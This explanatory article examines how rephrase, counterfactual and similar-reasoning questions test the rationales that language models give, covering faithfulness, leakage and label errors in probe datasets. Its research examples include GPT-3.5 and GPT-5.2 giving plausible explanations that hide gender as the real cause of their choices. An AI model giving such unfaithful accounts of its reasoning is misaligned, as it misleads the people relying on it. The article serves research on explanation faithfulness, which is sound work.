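# Rephrase, counterfactual and similar-reasoning questions as tests of a model's explanations

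## Rationales, faithfulness and testing on new questions

A language model can give a written reason along with its answer to a question. Researchers call this text a rationale or an explanation. People also write rationales, for instance when they build a dataset of questions with worked answers. A rationale may teach its reader something or describe how the model arrived at its answer, but it can sound sensible without doing either. One way to check is to ask new questions that resemble the original and see how far the rationale helps with them.

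The question "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" comes from StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions that a reader can only answer by working out which unstated facts matter. The dataset's human-written rationale (the gold rationale) states that the singer's birth name was James Newell Osterberg Jr. and that his father was James Newell Osterberg Sr., so the answer is yes. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted the new questions that can be derived from such an original into three kinds, which are rephrase, counterfactual and similar-reasoning questions. They call these generalization questions, though "probe questions" is a plainer name. The rephrase in the table is theirs, but they print no counterfactual or similar-reasoning question for Iggy Pop, so the examples in those two rows were made up to fit their definitions.

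| Kind of question | Relation to the original | Example | Correct answer | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | Was Iggy Pop named after his father? | Yes | StrategyQA |
| Rephrase | Same question in substantially new words | Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father? | Yes | Joshi and colleagues |
| Counterfactual | Same reasoning steps, opposite answer | Did Iggy Pop's parents give him a different first name from his father's? | No | Made up |
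| Similar-reasoning | Reuses the reasoning, or one step of it | Was Iggy Pop's father called James? | Yes | Made up |

The study's examples of the last two kinds use other original questions. One asks whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disney Land, and its rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The counterfactual question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disney Land, and the answer is no. Another original question asks whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health, and the similar-reasoning question asks the same about oranges.

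A reader who has never heard of Iggy Pop can answer all three probes from the two names in the rationale. It is less clear what this would show, because a rationale can be good in several largely unrelated ways.

### Four qualities of a rationale

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's answer. Earlier researchers had often treated the two as the same, but an explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations people have written, which gets better at producing text that people accept even though nothing in its training ties that text to the process behind the decision. They worry most about settings like a courtroom,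 where a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. A judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would take the accompanying explanation as an account of the model's reasoning.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it only approximates the process it describes, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it doesn't match that process. They want faithfulness judged by degree instead, perhaps for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

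In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) describe a case where a model's explanations were plausible but not faithful. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and included a line about each candidate's character and skills. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited traits, skills and age. They then swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged. If gender had played no part, the model should have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. No explanation in either round mentioned gender, though each seemed reasonable when read by itself.

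A third quality, human utility, is how much a rationale improves the reader's performance. Joshi and colleagues measure it by having a person answer a question, read the rationale, and answer again. The rationale is "useful" if the person was wrong before reading it and right after, and "not useful" if the person is wrong after reading it, whatever their first answer was. If the person was right both times, the verdict is "unsure", since they may have known the answer all along. Joshi and colleagues distinguish utility from plausibility, which they describe as people's judgement of whether a rationale supports the model's answer.

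A rationale can be useful even if it is false. The study lists as useful one rationale for the question of whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It gives the late 1600s as the start of the movement and 1888 as the year of Capone's birth. Both dates are wrong (the movement belongs to the 1920s, and Capone was born in 1899), but they still lead to the correct answer, yes, because the books existed in his lifetime on either set of dates.

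The last quality is simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. For a rationale, simulatability is how well a reader who has seen it can predict the model's answers. The reader may be another model standing in for a person. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, which they define as allowing any predictor, human or machine. They give the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers that determine its output. As an explanation, these would be perfectly faithful, but a human reader could not predict anything from them.

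### Why the original question is a poor test

Rationales tend to give away the answer to the question they were written for, which researchers call leakage. This undermines the obvious test of a rationale, which is to show it to someone and ask them that question. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that was given a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The model picked "exhaustion" and explained that someone running too hard is "likely to be exhausted". A reader can match that explanation to the option without thinking about running.

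Explanations usually give away the answer. Hase and colleagues estimated how often this happens by training a model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. By this estimate, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked the answer in CoS-E, a set of explanations for common-sense questions, and about 97% did in e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The researchers do not regard leakage as a fault, since a good explanation of why the answer is yes will usually make it clear that the answer is yes. But it makes a reader's success on the original question poor evidence that the reader used the explanation's reasoning. The reader may also have been able to answer without any explanation, which is why careful researchers first measure readers' accuracy without one.

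Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and testing, and they used separate items for each in their own forward-prediction test. Chen and colleagues argue that if explanations only help with the inputs they explain, people have to read one for every input and never learn how the model behaves in general.

Testing on a new question makes copying the original answer less effective. A reader who takes only the answer "yes" from the Iggy Pop rationale gets the counterfactual question wrong, and has to go back to the two names to do better. But the same reader gets the rephrased question right, because its answer is the same by design, and also happens to get the made-up similar-reasoning question right. New questions may also require knowledge that the rationale doesn't supply. If the similar-reasoning question had been about a different singer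 and a different father, a reader could have understood the rationale completely and still not known the answer.

### The correct answer and the model's own answer

An evaluator can score a reader's answers to probe questions against the correct answers, which tests whether the rationale helps the reader answer correctly. The evaluator can also score them against the explained model's own answers to the same questions, right or wrong, which tests whether the rationale lets the reader predict the model.

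Chen and colleagues give an example of how an explanation can be false and still help a reader predict a model's answers. A model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who believes this will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the reader has predicted its answer correctly but learned something false about birds.

An explanation can also be coherent and factually correct but mislead readers about the model's other answers. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the model to say that pork belly is hard to find there as well, but it said the opposite. Newer models do this too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2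 a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model did nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

When the model gets a question right, its answer and the true answer are the same, so the two answer keys are easy to confuse. If a model answers 90% of the probe questions correctly, a reader who knows the true answers can ignore the explanation, give those answers, and still predict the model 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal balanced their items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that knowing the truth didn't help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, addressed the problem partly through their instructions, which described the model as a robot and told participants to predict the robot's answer, not give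 their own view of the correct one.

Only the model's own answers have much bearing on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. They also warn against using readers' task performance, and show why with an invented system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the text. The system highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

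Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it is still a test of behaviour. Researchers settle for it because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*, so they can't check an explanation against those causes directly. Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. That requirement seems reasonable, but it doesn't follow that every explanation that helps with prediction is faithful. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation.

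The three-way scheme of rephrase, counterfactual and similar-reasoning questions marks responses against the correct answers. Joshi and colleagues, who presented it at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, wanted to measure human utility, meaning whether a rationale gives a layperson the knowledge to solve a task they could not otherwise solve. They avoided tasks where people already outdo models, reasoning that a machine's rationale there could only serve to establish trust or to be faithful. In their experiments, the questions are answered by people or by separate models standing in for them. The model that wrote the rationale never answers them, so the results cannot show whether its behaviour fits what it wrote. A rationale can also be useful without reflecting any model's reasoning, as with the gold rationale for Iggy Pop, which people wrote.

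### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Later researchers did use related questions to study faithfulness and called them counterfactuals, but they rarely meant what Joshi and colleagues meant. In the three-way scheme, a counterfactual question needs the same reasoning steps as the original but has the opposite correct answer. Hong and Roth, reviewing the term, mention similar earlier work in language research, in which dataset builders made small edits by hand to their own test examples, usually reversing the correct label.

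For Chen and colleagues, a counterfactual is any related input on which a reader might use the explanation. The penguin question counts, even though the explanation leads a reader to expect the same answer as for eagles. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a similarly broad definition, which keeps the background text and replaces the original question with a different one. Mayne and colleagues use similar inputs, such as two patient descriptions that differ in one or two features. None of these definitions requires the answer to change. The question of whether Iggy Pop's father was called James is a similar-reasoning question in the three-way scheme, but it would count as a counterfactual under Chen and colleagues' definition.

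In a third use, the researcher changes one thing that might have caused the model's answer, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the answer changes. Matton and colleagues' gender swap is a counterfactual of this kind. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words. Their model read a description of a man in a black suit and judged that the sentence "A tall person in a suit" might or might not be true of him. When they changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model called it a contradiction and explained that a man is not a tall person. The inserted word changed the verdict but was missing from the explanation, so they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

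Karvonen and colleagues apply the same logic to mistakes that models make on ordinary requests. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the error in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b" and the arithmetic stayed the same. The correct answer was the same in both versions, so the renamed version is not a counterfactual by Joshi and colleagues' definition.

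## How the questions are written, checked and labelled

Anyone who labels a question a counterfactual in the three-way scheme is claiming to know the correct answers to both that question and the original. Joshi and colleagues had a language model write thousands of probe questions and paid people to check them. But for two of the three kinds, they filled in the label by a rule and didn't have the answer checked separately.

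### The original questions

All the original questions come from StrategyQA, which Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* Each crowd worker received the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "silk", with a short description and an expected answer of yes or no. The worker then wrote a question about the topic that had this answer, and listed the facts needed to reach it. Geva and colleagues chose the expected answer at random, but favoured whichever was rarer in the collection so far, to keep yes and no roughly balanced. They also rejected questions as too easy if at least four out of five trained models answered them correctly.

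Every question had to have a definite answer, or at least a very likely one, which ruled out "Does chocolate taste better than vanilla?" For example, the answer to "Does wood conduct electricity?" counted as no, although damp wood might conduct it.

StrategyQA has 2,780 questions, but its test set comes without answers. The dataset's publisher, the Allen Institute for AI, lists 2,290 training examples, and Joshi and colleagues divided that number into 1,648 questions for training, 184 for validation and 458 for testing. They joined the reasoning steps supplied with the dataset to form each question's gold rationale. In the examples they print, these rationales read as short lists of facts.

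### Writing the candidates

Joshi and colleagues wrote one prompt for each kind of probe question. Each prompt began with an instruction and six worked examples, and ended with the original question for the model to work on. The examples came from the training set and were the same for every original question.

The rephrase prompt shows the model questions without any rationale and asks it to reword and answer them. The counterfactual prompt also supplies the facts and asks for a question that "negates the question". Its demonstrations contain no answers. The similar-reasoning prompt supplies the facts too, and asks for a similar question and its answer.

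An early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, wrote five candidates of each kind for each original question, or fifteen in all. Joshi and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how much its word choices vary, to 0.7. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each next word with the probability it has calculated. At 0.7, a word that was twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable. The model therefore uses its most probable wordings more often, but still produces different questions from the same prompt.

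### Checking the candidates

Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged whether a reader could answer each candidate question from the gold rationale, what the answer was, and whether the question was of the intended kind. The first check matters most for similar-reasoning questions, which could otherwise depend on facts the reader has never seen. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and Joshi and colleagues removed people who finished tasks in under five seconds.

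They report the workers' agreement as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68. This statistic compares the disagreement observed among annotators with the disagreement expected if they had answered by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.68, the workers disagreed about a third as often as chance would predict. Joshi and colleagues call this high, and it is much higher than the 0.18 they found when people answered StrategyQA questions without a rationale. But they give only one figure for the whole validation task, so agreement may have been strong on whether a question was answerable and weaker on whether it was a counterfactual. They also don't explain what happened when the three workers were split.

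| Part of the dataset | Original questions | Probe questions kept | Average per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,648 | 9,659 | 5.86 |
| Validation | 184 | 1,164 | 6.32 |
| Test | 458 | 2,608 | 5.70 |

That makes 13,431 probe questions. If GPT-3 wrote all fifteen candidates for every original, it wrote 34,350, and about 39% of them were kept. Joshi and colleagues do not report how many of the rest were dropped for each reason. Some were probably duplicates, since there are only so many ways to reword a short question, but the workers may also have rejected a large share as faulty.

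### Where the labels come from

| Kind | Label | Did workers check the answer separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Same answer as the original | No |
| Counterfactual | Opposite answer to the original | No |
| Similar-reasoning | Its own answer, first proposed by GPT-3 | Yes |

Joshi and colleagues write in their general description of the validation that workers answered every generated question. But according to their more specific description of the questionnaire, only similar-reasoning questions went through answer validation, and they assumed that a rephrase had the same answer as the original and a counterfactual had the opposite answer.

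GPT-3's proposed answers needed checking. When the same version of GPT-3 answered StrategyQA's own test questions and gave rationales, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The similar-reasoning questions were easier because the prompt contained the relevant facts, but one of the published demonstrations (discussed below) still has a wrong answer.

The rule for the other two kinds saves work, but it passes on any mistake in the original label. If StrategyQA has the wrong answer to a question, a faithful rewording gets the same answer and a true opposite gets the reverse, so both labels are wrong. Some of StrategyQA's labels are open to dispute. In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, the answer to "Is a pound sterling valuable?" is no. The supporting facts include that the pound is backed by government decree and has no intrinsic value, but also that it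 was worth about 1.24 US dollars in May 2020, so a reader could reasonably answer yes. Chen and colleagues similarly note that StrategyQA's "yes" to whether a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca might not reflect reality.

The rephrase prompt includes an example with a doubtful label. The original question is whether the Dragon Ball franchise has fewer shows and movies than Friday the 13th, and StrategyQA's answer is yes. The dataset's supporting facts list six television series, three television specials and two direct-to-video spinoffs for Dragon Ball, against twelve films and one series for Friday the 13th. That is eleven against thirteen, but the Dragon Ball count omits well over a dozen cinema films. With those included, the answer is no. The demonstration rewords the question accurately but keeps the wrong answer.

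The rule also fails when the new question doesn't have the assumed relation to the original. The rephrase "Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father?" is close enough to the original for most purposes, but a reader who takes "name" to mean his stage name has a reason to answer no. Opposites are even harder to judge from the wording. In one counterfactual demonstration, the original question is whether Moon Jae-in, the former president of South Korea, was born outside Khanbaliq, the Mongol winter capital that stood at the centre of what is now Beijing. The new question is whether he was born in Beijing. The answers are yes and no, as they should be, but only because he was born in Geoje, in South Korea. For somebody born in a Beijing suburb, both answers would be yes.

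Questions about size can have a similar problem. "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is A smaller than B?" can't both have the answer yes, but both have the answer no if A and B are the same size. Logicians call such a pair contraries. In a pair of contradictories, such as "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is A no bigger than B?", exactly one question must have the answer yes. If a question writer uses a contrary, reversing a "yes" always gives the right label, but reversing a "no" may not.

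#### What a false label does to the score

If a label is false, a reader who understands the rationale and answers correctly is marked wrong, and a reader who gets it wrong is marked right. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the labels are false and that readers do equally well on the questions with true and false labels. A reader whose real accuracy is *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

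Label errors have the same effect before and after the reader sees the rationale, so the measured improvement is the real improvement multiplied by (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the fraction of labels that are false. If 10% of the labels are false, a real gain of 20 percentage points is measured as 16.

Errors of this sort make a useful rationale look less useful, but they don't make it look harmful unless more than half the labels are false. This assumes that readers do equally well on both groups, which may not be true. Suppose a counterfactual question has the same answer as the original but is labelled with the opposite one. A reader who works out the answer from the rationale is marked wrong, while one who just reverses the original answer is marked right. A rationale that led readers to work out the answer would therefore lower their scores on these questions.

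The workers' check on whether a question fits its kind offers some protection against mistakes, because a worker has to notice that the answer changes to judge properly that a question is a counterfactual. But if a worker approves a question because it looks like a negation, there is no separate answer to reveal the mistake.

### Mistakes in the demonstrations

Joshi and colleagues print all eighteen demonstrations, six for each kind of question. At least two of them, both about the Yeti, contain mistakes. The team chose the demonstrations themselves, so these are probably cleaner than the questions GPT-3 wrote.

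The original question is "Would a Yeti be likely to have prehensile limbs?" The accompanying facts explain that prehensile limbs can grasp, and that the animals Yetis are said to resemble can grasp things with their hands or toes, so the answer is yes. The counterfactual demonstration is "Is a Yeti able to grasp items with its hands or toes?" The same facts make the answer to this question yes too, so it does not reverse the original answer. It is closer to a rephrase, with "prehensile" replaced by its definition, but the labelling rule would mark its answer as no.

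The Yeti appears again in a similar-reasoning demonstration, with the new question "Will a Yeti fail to grasp items with its hands or toes?" The printed answer is "True", although the facts support the opposite answer.

The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two questions. "Will a Yeti fail to grasp items" would have been a proper counterfactual, since its answer is no, and "Is a Yeti able to grasp items" would have been an acceptable similar-reasoning question with the answer "True". If they were swapped, this was a clerical error rather than a misunderstanding of the definitions. If the published list matches the prompts, one of the six examples in every counterfactual prompt given to GPT-3 was a "negation" that negates nothing, and one of the six in every similar-reasoning prompt had an answer that contradicts its context.

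The other five counterfactual demonstrations do reverse the answer, but they don't all keep the same reasoning steps. One original asks whether keelhauling, a naval punishment in which sailors dragged a man under the ship, would be fair under the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution. The reasoning is that keelhauling is torture, torture is cruel, and the amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishment. The counterfactual asks only whether keelhauling would be considered cruel, which doesn't require the amendment. By the definitions, this is a similar-reasoning question, because it uses part of the original's reasoning, though it has the opposite answer. A worker could reasonably have approved it as either a counterfactual or a similar-reasoning question.

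Eighteen demonstrations are far too few to estimate how many of the 13,431 questions have false labels or are in the wrong category. But they show that the people who designed the scheme missed some errors, so it is hard to assume that crowd workers, who spent well under a minute on a typical item in the study's tasks, caught nearly all the errors in the questions.

### Too many yeses?

All six rephrase demonstrations and all six similar-reasoning demonstrations have the answer "True". Language models often pick up patterns in their examples, including which answer is most common, so GPT-3 may have been biased towards "True" whatever the question was.

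This should matter little for rephrases. Their labels come from StrategyQA, where Geva and colleagues balanced the answers, and don't depend on GPT-3's own answer if Joshi and colleagues followed their rule. Counterfactual labels are the reverse of StrategyQA's, so they should be roughly balanced too. Some imbalance is still possible because the number of questions that pass the checks varies by original question. For example, if candidates derived from "yes" questions were more likely to pass, more rephrases would have the answer yes and more counterfactuals would have the answer no.

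Similar-reasoning questions are more exposed to an imbalance toward "True", because GPT-3 wrote both the question and the answer after seeing six examples that ended in "True". If it answered "True" to a question whose answer is no, the workers could correct the answer or discard the question. But the examples could also have led GPT-3 to favour questions whose answer really is yes. Validation wouldn't correct that imbalance, because each of these questions is valid and correctly labelled, and the imbalance shows only when the answers are counted across the whole set.

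If the correct answer to 70% of the similar-reasoning questions were yes, a reader who always said yes would score 70%. A rationale that only made readers more likely to say yes would also raise their scores, even if they learned nothing from it. The usual remedy is to report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, or to average the two figures so that both answers count equally.

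In the paper, Joshi and colleagues do not divide the totals by kind or by answer. The data they released lists each probe question with its answer and kind, so anyone can count the labels before using it.

### Why the questions are all yes/no

Geva and colleagues limited StrategyQA to yes/no questions so they could focus on making the questions complex. The restriction happened to suit the three-way scheme. Joshi and colleagues also measured human utility on OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice questions, but created probe questions only for StrategyQA.

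When a question has only two possible answers, ruling one out leaves the other, so "opposite answer" has a clear meaning and a rule can supply the label. This doesn't work for e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, which has three possible answers. "Follows" and "contradicts" look like opposites, but the third answer, "neither", has no opposite.

Counterfactual versions of multiple-choice questions are harder to write, because the original answer may have no clear opposite. Suppose the original question is "Which of these is a mammal: a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or an octopus?" (a made-up example). Negating it gives "Which of these is not a mammal?", which has three correct answers. The writer could instead ask which one is a bird (the penguin), which one is a fish (the shark) or which one has no backbone (the octopus), but none of these answers is more "opposite" to a dolphin than the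 others.

Someone writing a counterfactual for this question therefore has to decide which option should become correct and make sure the new question rules out the other three. They also need to check that the original rationale covers the new answer, because otherwise the question tests what the reader already knew. For example, a rationale based on dolphins breathing air and feeding their young on milk explains why the dolphin is a mammal, but it won't help a reader find the bird.

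The writer then has to supply the label, which must be checked like that of a similar-reasoning question. This takes more work, but the question is harder to guess. A reader who knows only that the answer has changed will always get a yes/no counterfactual right, but has a one-in-three chance when there are four options.

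## Rephrase and counterfactual questions

Rephrases and yes/no counterfactuals both take their labels from the original answer, but they catch different mistakes. A reader who has tied the answer to the wording of the original question may get the rephrase wrong, while one who has learned the answer but not the relation behind it may get the counterfactual wrong. However, a reader who knows the original answer can sometimes get both right without understanding the rationale.

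### Rewording a question without changing its meaning

In one of the demonstrations they gave GPT-3, Joshi and colleagues reworded "Are Christmas trees dissimilar to deciduous trees?" as "Are Christmas trees different from deciduous trees?" Suppose the rationale were "Christmas trees are dissimilar to deciduous trees because they keep their needles in winter." A reader could answer the original question just by spotting the same phrase in the question and the rationale. To answer the reworded question, the reader would have to know that "dissimilar" and "different" mean the same thing.

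Older language models often failed to recognize synonyms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa could tell if two questions had the same meaning. On simple pairs such as "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?", BERT was wrong 22.8% of the time and RoBERTa 39.2%.

Joshi and colleagues avoided trivial rewordings, such as changing a preposition or removing an adverb, because these produce near duplicates of the original. A reader who only matches words would get a near duplicate right too, so it would add almost nothing to the original question. They don't give a cut-off for how different a rephrase must be. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, set one for their own paraphrases:

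overlap = words the two questions share ÷ words in the shorter question

A paraphrase was kept only if its overlap with the original question was below 0.8. Changing "inside" to "in" in "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" leaves seven of the eight words unchanged, so the overlap is 0.875 and the paraphrase would be rejected. The Iggy Pop rephrase has an overlap of about 0.71 and would be kept.

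Changing more words in a question increases the risk of changing its meaning. Another of Joshi and colleagues' demonstrations turns "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?" into one about whether more people "have connection with" Genghis Khan. Somebody who studies Roman history has a connection with Caesar but probably isn't related to him, so the two questions could have different answers.

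Adding one word can change a question's meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues paired "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" with "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?", and RoBERTa missed the difference in 78% of such pairs. Whether an edit changes the meaning can also depend on the question. Swapping the names changes the meaning of "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" but not of "Is Nicole related to Heather?"

Faghih and colleagues used two automatic checks for changes of meaning. One language model judged whether a question and its paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and another judged whether each implied the other. They discarded any paraphrase that failed either check. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement was between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Even careful filtering may therefore let through a few paraphrases that change the question.

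### The Kremlin question in full

The rationale for the Kremlin question supports its answer in four steps, the last two of which the reader has to supply:

1. The Kremlin takes up 68 acres.
2. Disney Land takes up 85 acres.
3. 68 is less than 85, so the Kremlin is smaller.
4. A smaller site can fit inside a larger one, so the answer is yes.

The counterfactual is "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" Answering it requires the first three steps, but the answer is now no because the Kremlin is smaller. The question reverses the relation, from "fit inside" to "bigger than", and leaves both areas unchanged.

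The reasoning differs slightly because step 4 also depends on shape. A strip of land 100 feet wide and more than five miles long would also cover 68 acres, but it wouldn't fit inside Disney Land. The counterfactual doesn't have this complication, so it is slightly easier than the original.

Changing a fact while keeping the relation can also reverse the answer. For example, the answer to "If the Kremlin took up 95 acres, could it fit inside Disney Land?" is also no. The table compares how three readers would do if each relied only on what they took from the rationale. The rephrase and the changed-fact question are made up.

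| Question | Correct answer | Reader who remembers only "yes" | Reader who remembers that the Kremlin is smaller | Reader who compares the areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land? | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Rephrase: Is Disney Land large enough to hold the Moscow Kremlin? | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Counterfactual: Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land? | No | Wrong | Right | Right |
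| Changed fact: If the Kremlin took up 95 acres, could it fit inside Disney Land? | No | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A reader who remembers only "yes" fails the counterfactual question. But a reader who remembers that the Kremlin is smaller will answer it correctly, even without remembering either area. That reader fails the changed-fact question, which requires a new comparison between 95 and 85.

The counterfactual tests whether the reader knows what the stated facts imply, while the changed-fact question tests whether they can apply the same reasoning to new facts. The changed-fact question also depends less on the rationale's content, since it supplies the Kremlin's area and the reader needs only the 85 acres from the rationale. Evaluators should include some questions where the change makes no difference, such as a Kremlin of 80 acres. Otherwise, readers could learn to reverse the answer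 whenever they see "if".

Either version would fit Joshi and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual, since both reuse the reasoning and reverse the answer. But the Kremlin counterfactual and the six demonstrations in their prompt leave the facts unchanged.

### Copying and reversing

Suppose a reader knows the correct answer to the original question and has no rationale. Here is what they would score on the probe questions by following a fixed strategy:

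| Strategy | Rephrases | Counterfactuals | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copy the original answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always reverse it | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recognise the kind, then copy or reverse | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If half the questions are rephrases and half are counterfactuals, a reader who always copies the model's original answer does no better than guessing. If 70% are rephrases, the same reader scores 70%. Even with an equal mix, a reader who can tell the two kinds of question apart can score well without using the explanation.

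Readers can often distinguish rephrase questions from counterfactual ones by the wording alone. For example, one counterfactual demonstration turns "Does walking across Amazonas put a person's life at risk?" into "Is Amazonas a safe place?" If you know the answer to the first is yes, you can answer no to the second without knowing what or where Amazonas is.

Joshi and colleagues didn't tell participants which kind of question they were answering. This makes the shortcut harder to use, but the wording can still reveal the kind. Participants also went through the original question and its rationale before seeing the follow-up question, so they already had an answer to copy or reverse.

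To see how much hiding the kind helps, let *p* be the probability that the reader has the original answer right and *q* the probability that they recognise the kind of question correctly. If the two are independent, copying and reversing gives an expected score of

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The second term accounts for two mistakes cancelling out, which happens when a question has only two answers. With *p* and *q* both at 0.9, the reader scores 82%. If the reader can't tell the kinds apart at all, *q* is 0.5 and the score is 50%, however well they know the original answer. Hiding the kind therefore works only to the extent that it lowers *q* towards 0.5.

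Leakage raises *p*, the reader's accuracy on the original question. Suppose readers can tell rephrases from counterfactuals 90% of the time, and a rationale consisting of only the word "yes" or "no" raises *p* from 60% to 95%. Their expected score on the probe questions then rises from 58% to 86%. The improvement is the same for both kinds of question, because readers copy the leaked answer for rephrases and reverse it for counterfactuals. The rationale would look very useful even though it contains no reasoning.

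If a reader always copied the leaked answer, the same leak would instead raise their score on rephrases from 60% to 95% and lower their score on counterfactuals from 40% to 5%. If a rationale helps with rephrases and hurts on counterfactuals, readers are probably copying the answer. If it helps with both, they may have followed the reasoning, or they may have copied the answer for rephrases and reversed it for counterfactuals.

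Adding similar-reasoning questions limits the shortcut, since their answers don't follow from the original answer. But in a set with equal numbers of all three kinds, a reader who got every rephrase question right by copying the original answer, got every counterfactual question right by reversing it, and guessed on the rest would still average 83%. It is better to report accuracy on each kind separately.

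A more direct control is to give some readers the original question and its correct answer, but no rationale. Their score shows how well readers do with only the answer and their own knowledge, and only an improvement on that score is evidence that the rest of the rationale helped. Joshi and colleagues' before-and-after comparison counted any benefit from a leaked answer as a benefit of the rationale.

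Question writers can also make the kinds of question harder to recognise. "Would it be wrong to say that the Kremlin is too big for Disney Land?" is a rephrase, but it looks like a negation. But a reader who fully understands the rationale may still get it wrong because the sentence is confusing.

### Earlier tests with the same logic

Researchers compared a model's answers to related inputs before Joshi and colleagues applied the idea to rationales. Ribeiro and colleagues included two such comparisons in CheckList, their 2020 method for testing language systems. They took the idea from software engineering, where a tester may know how a change to the input should affect the output without knowing the right output.

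In an invariance test, changing the input shouldn't affect the output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline shouldn't affect whether a system classes the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial system failed this test 20.8% of the time. In a directional expectation test, the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive, but adding negative phrases like this made Google's rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

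Rephrases resemble CheckList's invariance tests and counterfactuals resemble its directional tests, but Joshi and colleagues score them differently. The CheckList tests compare a system's outputs with each other and don't need a correct answer, so a system that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test. A reader who gives the same wrong answer to a question and its rephrase is marked wrong. A directional test can also be less demanding than a counterfactual, which always requires the opposite answer.

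Two other projects from 2020 relied on small edits that change the correct label. Matt Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make such edits to existing test examples, and called the resulting groups contrast sets. A model that has learned the intended distinction should get the edited examples right as well as the originals. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues used such edits for training. They asked people to revise film reviews and sentence pairs just enough to make a different label correct, and called the result counterfactually augmented data. When a model trains on both versions, words that appear in both are no longer a reliable clue to the label.

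### Swapping the question or the reasoning

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual questions to test whether models rely on the reasoning they are given. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite questions from StrategyQA so that the answer changed, and removed bad rewrites by hand. Their StrategyQA test set had 500 items. In one example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" The answer changes from no to yes because Poseidon and Neptune are both sea gods, while Vulcan is the god of fire.

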